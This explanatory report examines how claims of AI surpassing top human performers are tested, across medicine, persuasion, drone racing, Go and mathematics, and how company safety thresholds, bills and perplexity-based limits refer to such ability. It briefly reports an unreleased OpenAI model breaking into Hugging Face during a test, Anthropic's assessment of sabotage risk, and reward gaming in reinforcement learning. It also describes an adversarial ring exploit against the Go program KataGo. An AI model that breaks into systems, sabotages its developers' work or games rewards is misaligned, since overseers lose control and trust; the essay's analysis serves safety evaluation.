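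The third example is GPT-4, which OpenAI reported in 2023 had scored around the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?* describes a re-analysis by the legal scholar Eric Martínez that put it at the 69th percentile of all candidates and the 48th, or about average, of those who passed. Martínez explained that the 90th percentile came from a February sitting, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July.

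Human baselines are still generally weak. In a 2025 position paper, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 of them and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably.

### Diagnosis

Microsoft compared its recent diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with doctors. The system uses one language model to play five roles on an imagined medical panel. One member keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, another chooses tests, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The panel starts with two or three sentences about a patient. It can then ask questions and order tests, and a second AI system answers from the case file. A third AI system judges whether the final diagnosis is close enough to the published one that treatment would be largely the same.

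The study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors with textbooks and online references | Doctors without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%. References alone raised the doctors' score on the difficult cases by 14 points.

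An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), reports that the human participants were 21 practising doctors in the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They worked without reference materials and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. Their average score was 19.9%, and the best doctor scored 41%.

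KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) likewise describes the comparison group in the *Science* study as general physicians. According to 박's *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), TechCrunch pointed out that specialists or teams handle such cases in practice. A family doctor would normally refer these patients to someone else. The answer key consists of diagnoses that the journal published, usually after a hospital team had worked out what was wrong. In that sense, an organised group of doctors had already solved nearly every case, with the real patient in front of them and far more than 12 minutes.

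The study is good evidence that the system beats generalists who work alone on written cases. It doesn't measure the best human performance, because nobody gave the same cases to the best specialist in each disease. Microsoft nevertheless called its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

Headlines can also overstate the task an AI performed. Another 2026 study in *Science* tested a language model on physicians' reasoning tasks, and its press release said that the method had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praised the paper but objected to that claim. The model had listed possible diagnoses as a second opinion, but had not made decisions in real time or managed patients.

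### Persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), recruited stronger opponents in stages. AI was more persuasive than both ordinary people and elite competitive debaters. But debaters practise for tournaments, so the researchers then hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

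In written chats, the canvassers moved people's attitudes 6.9 percentage points, and AI moved them 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). In another experiment with real money, AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations.

This is a much better test of top human performance than one with crowdworkers, because the opponents persuade people for a living. Its main limitation is that canvassers usually talk to people, and writing takes away their voice, their face and much of their ability to read the other person's reactions. A canvasser who is outstanding in person may therefore be ordinary by text. The result supports the narrower claim that the AI is better than professional canvassers at persuading strangers by text, which is still worrying because so much persuasion now happens online.

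The confidence interval describes the difference between AI and the canvassers as a group. Even if the AI is certain to be more persuasive than the group, one of the 19 canvassers, or a canvasser at another firm, could be as persuasive as the AI.

### Racing against named champions

Some evaluations recruit known champions to avoid doubts about the opponents' skill. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann and colleagues raced their autonomous drone, Swift, against three human pilots on an indoor track.

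| Pilot | Title | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | Drone Racing League world champion, 2019 | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | MultiGP world cup champion, 2019 | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | Three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time, about half a second ahead of the best human time. But if Swift and the champions were equally good, Swift would still win at least 15 races 21% of the time. The races show that Swift was about as good as the champions, but not that it would win most races in a long series. Its fastest time does suggest that it had an advantage in pure speed.

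The conditions favoured each side in different ways. Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, against 220 for expert pilots, and had onboard sensors to measure motion that the pilots, flying remotely, could not feel. The pilots had cameras that sent four times as many images per second, and a week to practise on the track. Kaufmann and colleagues reported these conditions, so readers can judge how far the result depends on skill. They also named the champions, so anyone can look up their records.

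### When experts write the answer key

The result of a race doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but in many fields expert opinion is the only available answer key. A test scored against it may be unable to detect an AI that is better than the experts.

Manheim gives the example of an AI that finds cancer on a scan where no radiologist can see it. If the evaluation uses radiologists' opinions as the answer key, the AI loses a point. It might be proved right a year later, when the tumour has grown, but only if someone goes back to check. The problem is worse with treatment, because doctors would reject a better prescription that looked wrong to them, and nobody would find out whether it worked.

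*TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests whether models can judge AI safety research. In each of its 92 questions, the model has to choose which of two research proposals experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With 92 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the model's score is about 50% to 69%, so the model may have done little better than chance. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models and found that two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

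The human figure is low for a ceiling. Experts who disagree about a pair can't both be right, so some of the labels are probably wrong. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, work out how much a pattern of agreement reveals about accuracy when nobody knows the true answers. Suppose two people label the same items and are correct with probabilities p and q. If one person's being right makes the other at least as likely to be right, both are right on at least pq of the items. They agree on all of those, and may also agree on some wrong answers, so

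agreement ≥ pq.

If two experts are equally accurate, neither can be right more often than the square root of their rate of agreement. Experts who agree on 77% of pairs are therefore right at most 88% of the time, since √0.77 ≈ 0.88. A perfect judge of research would match such an expert's labels on at most 88% of pairs. Another expert who tends to make the same mistakes could match more of them, and so appear better than the perfect judge.

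Xu and colleagues test whether a model is superhuman by comparing an upper limit on the human labellers' average accuracy with a lower limit on the model's accuracy. The upper limit is the square root of the labellers' average agreement with one another, and the lower limit is the model's agreement with their combined answer. If labellers agree on 64% of items, their average accuracy is at most 80%, so a model that matches the combined answer on 85% of items must be more accurate than the average labeller. Allowing for limited samples, they found that several models were very probably superhuman in this sense at judging the sentiment of a text and whether one sentence follows from another.

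The lower limit depends on the assumption that, where the combined human answer is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the wrong one. But a model that learned from human labels may well have learned the same mistakes. The method also does not measure the best labeller's accuracy, since one person could be right 95% of the time even if the average is 80%.

This leaves tests of judgment with a ceiling some way below perfection. *TASTE* could still show that a model had become a competent judge of research, but not that it had become much better than the experts. Researchers have since built more tests of research judgment, including *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments, and *rTaste* (2026), which covers the early stages of a project. Researchers could build a stronger answer key by carrying out both proposals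 in each pair and seeing which they learned more from, although this would take far more resources than asking for opinions.

### Experts who are not very good

As Shanteau's list suggests, an expert's qualifications do not reliably predict performance in some fields. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to explain why experts perform well in some fields but not others. Kahneman had long documented errors of judgment, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often excellent. They agreed that people can acquire reliable intuition under two conditions. The environment must contain regular clues to what will happen next, and people must have enough practice, with feedback, to learn those clues.

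Experts' confidence and seniority don't show whether their field meets these conditions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. He reported in 2005 that simple rules, such as assuming recent trends would continue, generally did at least as well as the experts. The more famous experts were, if anything, less accurate. An AI could therefore outperform a panel of well-known political commentators without forecasting well.

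The best human forecasters include the superforecasters, whom Tetlock's later project identified by their scores instead of their jobs. A test in a field with poor feedback should also identify top performers by their scores, and it should include a simple formula as a third competitor. Xu and colleagues recall that the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical models as early as 1954. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg found that a formula fitted to experts' own judgments could predict better than the experts. Unlike the experts, a formula weighs the same evidence in the same way every time. If a decades-old formula would also have beaten the experts, an AI's victory over them is not evidence of unusual ability.

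### The best of twenty

An evaluator who tests several experts may want to compare the AI with the one who scored highest. Chance then inflates the human score. Suppose 20 experts each answer the same 50 questions, and every one of them has a true accuracy of 70%. On average they get 35 right. The standard deviation of one expert's score is

√(50 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 3.2 questions,

and the highest of 20 such scores is typically about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. The "best" expert will therefore get about 41 right, or 82%, although no expert in the group is better than any other.

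An AI with a true accuracy of 75% would be better than all 20 people. Yet it would have only about a one-in-six chance of getting 41 or more on the same test, so the evaluator would usually conclude that it fell short of the best human score. Longer tests reduce this error. With 500 questions, the highest human score would be only about 74%.

Evaluators can correct for this by picking the top scorer on one set of questions and then measuring that person's ability on a second set. In the example, the top scorer's result would drop back to about 70%. An expert who really was better would keep most of the lead.

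The scores of Microsoft's 21 doctors, who completed an average of 36 cases each, illustrate how to check for this error. If every doctor had a true accuracy of 20% and did exactly 36 cases, the highest score would be about 33% by luck alone. The actual highest was 41%, so that doctor probably was better than the others, though perhaps by less than the score suggests.

The top score can also underestimate the human peak, because the best person in the profession is probably not among the 20 experts. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out, since the error from luck depends mainly on the number of questions, and the error from missing the best person depends on how the evaluator found the experts.

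Developers can make the same mistake with AI if they try many versions of a system and report only the highest score. Microsoft guarded against this by holding back the 56 newest cases until the design was final. For Atari, Toromanoff and colleagues averaged the scores from 100 consecutive games instead of reporting the score of the best agent from training.

### Results that no human had reached

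Some achievements seem to make human baselines unnecessary. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was among the most famous open problems in mathematics. Understanding AI reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. According to the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, outside computer checks also confirmed a proof of the generalised hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions.

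For 167 years, many of the best mathematicians wanted to prove the hypothesis and had every incentive to do so, but none did, so nobody had to recruit a sample of mathematicians for comparison. This record is a stronger baseline than any experiment could provide because it includes people who are now dead, people who would never answer an advertisement, and people who spent years on the problem. It also avoids the trouble with expert answer keys, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what experts believed beforehand.

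Being the first to do something is impressive only in proportion to how hard good people had tried before. Mathematicians prove new theorems every week, but most are new only because nobody had tried to prove them. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count for much more than a proof of a routine lemma because many good mathematicians have tried and failed to find one.

The proof provides little evidence about the breadth of AI's abilities, and none about diagnosis or persuasion. It is one result in a field that is unusually well suited to AI because computers can check the answers. Several equally famous problems, including P versus NP and the Hodge conjecture, were still open in late November 2026, as Yam News reported.

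It also doesn't show how reliable the system is, because a list of firsts contains only successes. A system that solves half the famous problems it attempts and a system that solves one in a thousand could both have produced this proof. To tell them apart, someone would have to choose a set of open problems in advance and publish the result of every attempt.

The human share is harder to determine. Alpöge, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The mathematician and the AI together surpassed every earlier mathematician at this problem, and Alpöge's account suggests that the AI did the hardest part at the end. The result doesn't show whether Claude would have found the proof alone, or whether someone with less mathematical knowledge could have guided it to the proof. Rerunning the work with less and less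 human help would be informative, but only with models that have never seen the published proof.

### Amateurs who beat Go programs

A system can surpass human champions and still have weaknesses that they never found. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, the superhuman program that Shin and colleagues used to grade professional moves. The opponent, which human amateurs could easily beat, won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

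The attack on the Go program KataGo relies mainly on the program misjudging ring-shaped groups of stones. In Go, a player captures a group by surrounding it completely. The attacker lets KataGo surround some of the attacker's stones with a large ring, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until it can no longer save the stones. A human player would usually notice the danger much earlier. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play.

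Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, asks whether a chess computer that could defeat a world champion but lose to an amateur would be good at chess. He distinguishes performance, which is how well a system does on a particular test, from capability, which is the underlying ability that explains its results and predicts how it will do elsewhere. KataGo performs far above the human peak against players who use normal strategies, but its capability has a gap that thousands of normal games did not reveal.

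Yudkowsky defines a weakly superhuman system as one that beats all humans most of the time. In 2023, KataGo easily met that standard against most people, but not against those who knew how to exploit it. Whether it was superhuman at Go depends on what its opponents knew about it, so the stated conditions should include that knowledge.

KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by adding examples of the attack to its training. Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). One repeatedly trained new attackers and then trained KataGo against them, and the other replaced KataGo's neural network with one of a different design. The defences stopped some of the older attacks, but newly trained attackers still won most games against every defended program, including 91% of games against the version KataGo's developers had retrained.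 Most of the successful attacks were again variations on the ring.

The victories over champions still count, but these results limit what those victories predict. A company that uses an AI for ordinary work may never encounter such a weakness, but a bank that uses an AI to stop fraud faces people who look for them and need to find only one. Evaluations for uses that attract attackers should give skilled people time and access to hunt for weaknesses before the test begins.

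### What a claim should state

Anyone who claims that an AI has surpassed top human performers should at least report the task, who the people were, their incentives, the time they had, the cost, the tools allowed and the uncertainty. Each of these changed the result in at least one of the cases above, or easily could have. Cost matters because an AI may need far more effort to match a person's strength. The same list applies to tests of hacking ability, which some AI companies tie to safety thresholds.

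The 2025 version of Microsoft's diagnosis study reports enough to fill in every row.

| What to state | Microsoft's diagnosis study, 2025 version |
|---|---|
| Task | Find the published diagnosis in a written, simulated case by asking questions and ordering tests |
| People | 21 generalist doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience |
| Incentives | Instructions to complete as many cases as possible, with no feedback on whether a diagnosis was right |
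| Time | No limit; the average was 11.8 minutes a case |
| Cost | Average test costs of $2,963 a case for doctors and $4,735 for the standard AI system |
| Tools | No books, search engines or AI for the doctors |
| Uncertainty | 764 human diagnoses on 56 cases; the top doctor's 41% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27% to 58% |

The row on incentives matters because doctors who are trying to finish many cases may stop investigating early. The doctors averaged 12 minutes on some of the hardest cases in medicine, which suggests that some did. Paying them for correct answers might have raised their scores.

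These facts support the claim that the AI system found the published diagnosis about four times as often as generalists who worked alone, quickly and without references. This is a much weaker claim than "better than the best doctors", but a hospital could act on it because it specifies which doctors the system outperformed and under what conditions.

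## How safety thresholds and laws refer to top human performance

An AI company that writes a safety policy must decide what a model has to be able to do before staff add protections or stop training it. The best-known policies are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most of their capability thresholds are functional thresholds, which describe what a system can do or cause without comparing it with people. The main exceptions concern AI research, because the companies worry that AI will speed up its own development.

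### Human standards in company policies

| Policy | Threshold | What the AI must do | Kind of standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Self-improvement, High | Help as much as giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Ordinary professional |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Self-improvement, Critical | Be a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Superhuman, or functional |
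| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biology, High | Give novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Functional |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | AI research, level 4 | Fully automate the work of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at Anthropic | Ordinary professional |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Weapons, level 3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Functional |
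| Anthropic, February 2026 | Automated research | Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Organised group |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Automation of AI research | Do the work of any Google team that tries to improve AI, at a similar cost | Organised group |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Cyber attacks | Help attackers enough to cause additional severe harm | Functional |

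The novices in OpenAI's biology threshold are people the AI helps. It doesn't have to outperform them, so the threshold counts as functional.

Only one of these thresholds uses the word "superhuman", and OpenAI's framework doesn't define it. A superhuman research agent might have to outperform the best research scientist alive, or only the scientists at OpenAI. OpenAI treats such an agent as a leading indicator of runaway self-improvement and the fivefold speed-up as a lagging one. Using a comparison with people as an early sign is sensible, because a company that waits for several months of accelerated progress has already let the acceleration happen. But the company has to be able to recognise the sign, and tests that use expert opinion as the answer key are poor at detecting a model that is better than the experts.

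A lower human standard should be easier to check. Anthropic employs entry-level researchers, so it could give them and a model the same work. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it relied partly on a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic still found it hard to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, which its policy requires for models that do cross it. The human standard therefore influenced a decision even though nobody had established whether the model met it.

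Google DeepMind's threshold includes a cost, which most comparisons with people leave out. Including the cost makes the threshold more definite, but an AI that did the same work at ten times the price would not meet it, even though a rich company might pay that much to get the work done in a tenth of the time.

### Thresholds that companies have acted on

The most consequential decisions have mostly followed functional thresholds. In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger security and misuse protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. Two months later, OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent because of the biology threshold. Neither company had shown that its model was better than the best biologist, and the thresholds did not require this.

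The clearest case is Astra, an OpenAI model with unusual hacking ability. Under OpenAI's framework, models rated High need safeguards before release, and models rated Critical also need them during development. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused work on Astra, put its largest training run on hold and stopped about two weeks of another kind of training. The company also required a new monitoring system for training its most capable models. The system checks every token, or fragment of text, that a model processes, is designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to the computing cost.

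These measures can't be attributed to the threshold alone, because one of OpenAI's unreleased models had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. A company might have paused after such an incident even without a threshold.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the threshold. It said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

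Evaluators need tests to decide whether a model meets such a description. For example, an outside evaluator might build a simulated company network that is well protected and has no intentional vulnerabilities. A model could then break in on every attempt, without human help, for about $150 each time.

This result would partly fit the threshold, since the model would have worked alone and found flaws that nobody had planted. But if nobody was actively defending the network, the test would be easier than a real attack. The test would also cover only one network, while OpenAI's description refers to "many" systems. "Many" and "well-protected" are as vague as "greatly" in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, so a functional threshold needs tests that make its wording specific.

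A comparison with the best human hackers would add little, because the danger comes from how many people could afford the attack, which the comparison doesn't measure. If five specialists could break into the same network in a month, at $15,000 each, the AI would not be superhuman at the task. But a criminal could pay for 500 of the AI's attempts with the $75,000 needed to hire the team once.

Functional thresholds can also move. If defenders use AI to find and repair their own flaws, "well-protected" will describe stronger systems next year, and a model that meets the threshold today might no longer meet it. The human peak similarly changes as people get better tools. A regulator can limit the problem in the same way, by keeping a copy of the test network and running every new model on it.

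### "Superintelligence" in laws and public statements

Company policies can use different thresholds for different dangers, while public campaigns and bills more often use a single word for all of them and define it differently from one another.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would last until there is strong public support for developing superintelligence and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely.

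"All humans" includes the champion of every field, so the description is the field-by-field reading with a margin added. An AI could be better than anyone at hacking and AI research and still not meet it because some people remained better at law or comedy. Supporters can reply that a ban on development applies to what a company is trying to build, so regulators wouldn't have to wait until a system had outperformed everyone. But regulators would still need a way to tell that a company was trying to build superintelligence, such as the size of its training runs, and the statement doesn't include one.

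The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, sets a much lower bar for performance. Under the bill, an "artificial superintelligence" must match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, but the bill doesn't specify which humans. The system must also be able to pursue broad goals on its own for long periods, and potentially be able to change itself in ways that could escape human control. These two functional conditions are closer to what worries the bill's supporters than the comparison with humans is.

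An AI that matches a typical adult at 60% of tasks would meet the bill's performance condition but fall far below the statement's standard. A politician could support a ban on "superintelligence" under one definition and then find that a law used the other.

The White House has broadened the word further. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. A company can meet these requirements without anyone comparing its models with people. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as, in effect, an agreement that the companies will police themselves.

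An executive order issued at the same time renames AI "super intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). If officials use the new name wherever they used to write "AI", it will apply to a program that sorts post as well as to Astra, so it can't mark a threshold between them.

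Some laws set thresholds that don't compare models with people. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines by comparison with the most advanced existing models. It presumes that a model has these capabilities if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It defines catastrophic risk partly by the damage, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident, though one way a model could contribute to that damage is by giving "expert-level" help with making a weapon.

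A threshold based on the number of calculations used in training can be applied before training starts, because developers can estimate that number in advance. But the number is a weak guide to danger. Better algorithms let developers build the same ability with less computing, so the models that fall under a fixed threshold get stronger every year.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical, so it can't distinguish Astra from a much stronger successor. On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a continuous measure, which has no top level, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

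Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, and before each token it gives a probability to every possible next one. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually came, p₂ to the second, and so on for N tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Suppose a passage has two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 2.08) / 2, or about 1.39, compared with 0 for a perfect predictor. The perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4, so on average the model did as well as if it had been guessing among four equally likely tokens.

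Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Log-perplexity is the pretraining loss, so it measures only the first stage. Pachocki published it for OpenAI's models on one fixed set of text. The figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and most of the abilities come from 杨's *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (2026).

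| Log-perplexity | Model | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Later models | Transformative ability in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A later model | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | None yet | New abilities that nobody can specify or test for |

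If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. This seemingly small increase accompanied the change from a chatbot that often failed at arithmetic to a system that solved problems mathematicians had worked on for years.

Pachocki proposed that companies agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measures. They would not pass a limit until their methods for understanding and monitoring AI had reached a specified milestone, such as a better tool for reading a model's reasoning.

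The scores don't show where to set such limits. Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. Pachocki matched abilities to scores afterwards, so a regulator can't use the table to predict what a model at 0.72 will do.

Text also contains some unpredictability that no model can remove, which sets a floor on error, and nobody knows how high that floor is. Lowering the error from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the remaining avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but only 12.5% if it is 0.2. 杨 reports that Pachocki concedes a tiny improvement near the floor could bring a large increase in intelligence. Equal improvements in perplexity therefore don't necessarily mean equal improvements in ability.

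### How fast the curve is falling

Two days after Pachocki's post, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the scores for METR. The post covers 13 models, tested on text from OpenAI's codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

The difference between the two rates matters a lot for a limit, because a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

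A forum post, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), argues that OpenAI was mainly catching up. By this account, the company had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, using computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. If so, the break in the curve reflects one company's delay, and progress should slow again once the backlog runs out.

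This explanation fits the earlier part of the curve. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. But a real acceleration is still possible. Later models should help distinguish the two explanations, because the fall should slow within a few models if OpenAI was catching up. Scores from other companies would help too, because those companies are unlikely to have had the same backlog at the same time.

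The curve may also contain measurement errors. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the scores don't correct for this. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 1,000. The loss per token is 0.91 if the tokenizer divides the passage into 1,100 tokens, and 1.00 if it divides it into 1,000. These scores differ by more than those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though the model predicts the passage equally well in both cases.

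### Limits "relative to people"

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on November 30, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal lets the limits loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The proposal also says a company should show that it has enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI recommended perplexity as the measure and called it the "closest approximation of model IQ".

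The post gave no number for the first limit. It also didn't specify who would check that companies complied or what would happen if they didn't. These are large gaps, though the post was presented as a starting point for an agreement that other companies would have to help write.

Choosing a measure is a deeper problem. A limit relative to people needs a human baseline and a unit for measuring the distance above it, and, as chess illustrates, much depends on the unit. Perplexity provides a scale, but OpenAI's scores include none for people, so a limit of 0.70 would be relative to GPT-4 rather than to people.

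The first principle also does not specify whether people's abilities include what they can do with AI. If they do, each new model loosens the limit on the next one.

### Similar loss, different capability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

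One is that it misses reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists examples from the article, with scores on a capability index that Anthropic calls AECI.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
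| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The OpenAI rows show a weakness in a limit based on loss alone. If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the rule would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable.

Companies could also game the measure by changing the mix of training material or the format of the test. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how steeply two curves fall but not the scores themselves. A shared test set would make the scores comparable, but companies would have to keep its text out of their training data, and they would have an incentive to train on very similar text.

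Kaplan's third objection is that a limit could distort training. A company that had reached the limit on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where the limit doesn't apply. That could be more dangerous, because a system that learns from rewards may get them in ways its developers didn't intend.

Pachocki had already conceded in his post that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering perplexity, and he proposed using other measures alongside perplexity. Kaplan also called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The disagreement is mostly about how much to rely on loss, and the comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5 is a strong reason not to use it alone.

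The next day, METR proposed an explanation for why OpenAI's perplexity scores break from their earlier trend while capability indices don't, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning before an answer, a skill that capability indices capture but perplexity does not. It presents this as a preliminary note that received less review than its usual reports.

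### People are worse than small models at predicting text

Someone could try to repair the proposal by measuring how well people predict text and putting their score on the curve. Shlegeris and colleagues measured this in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022). In one experiment, people reading passages from the internet guessed the next token correctly about 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right about half the time.

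Measuring human perplexity is harder, since nobody can write down a probability for each of 50,000 possible tokens. In the second experiment, people saw the real next token and one proposed by a language model, and said how likely each was to be the real one. Their answers were used to estimate perplexity. In both experiments, people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3.

AI was therefore better than the people tested at predicting text before ChatGPT existed. A limit defined as "no better than people at predicting text" would have banned all of those small models, although nobody would call them superintelligent. They could not reliably multiply two three-digit numbers, let alone find flaws in a well-protected network.

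The participants weren't champions, and almost nobody practises guessing tokens, which are often odd fragments of words. A person who trained for years might do much better, so the study doesn't measure the human peak. Finding that peak wouldn't help much anyway, because predicting text differs from the abilities people care about. A mathematician can fully understand a proof without being able to predict whether its next word is "hence" or "therefore".

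Log-perplexity is an average over tokens, so it doesn't show whether a model has become better at finding the key idea in a proof. Suppose a proof has 100 tokens, one of which contains the key idea. If a model raises the probability of that token from 1% to 50%, its log-perplexity on the proof falls by about 0.039, and it finds the idea half the time instead of almost never. Log-perplexity would fall by the same amount if the model instead raised the probability of each of the other 99 tokens from 90% to 93.6%, which would mostly improve its punctuation and phrasing.

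Perplexity can still track progress within one company, where the tests and methods stay fairly constant. But no perplexity score marks the point at which a model becomes as good as people in general, so perplexity can't define "relative to people".

### Monitoring as the first limit

Constantin reports that, by OpenAI's own criterion, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A company could test this without identifying the best human performer at any task.

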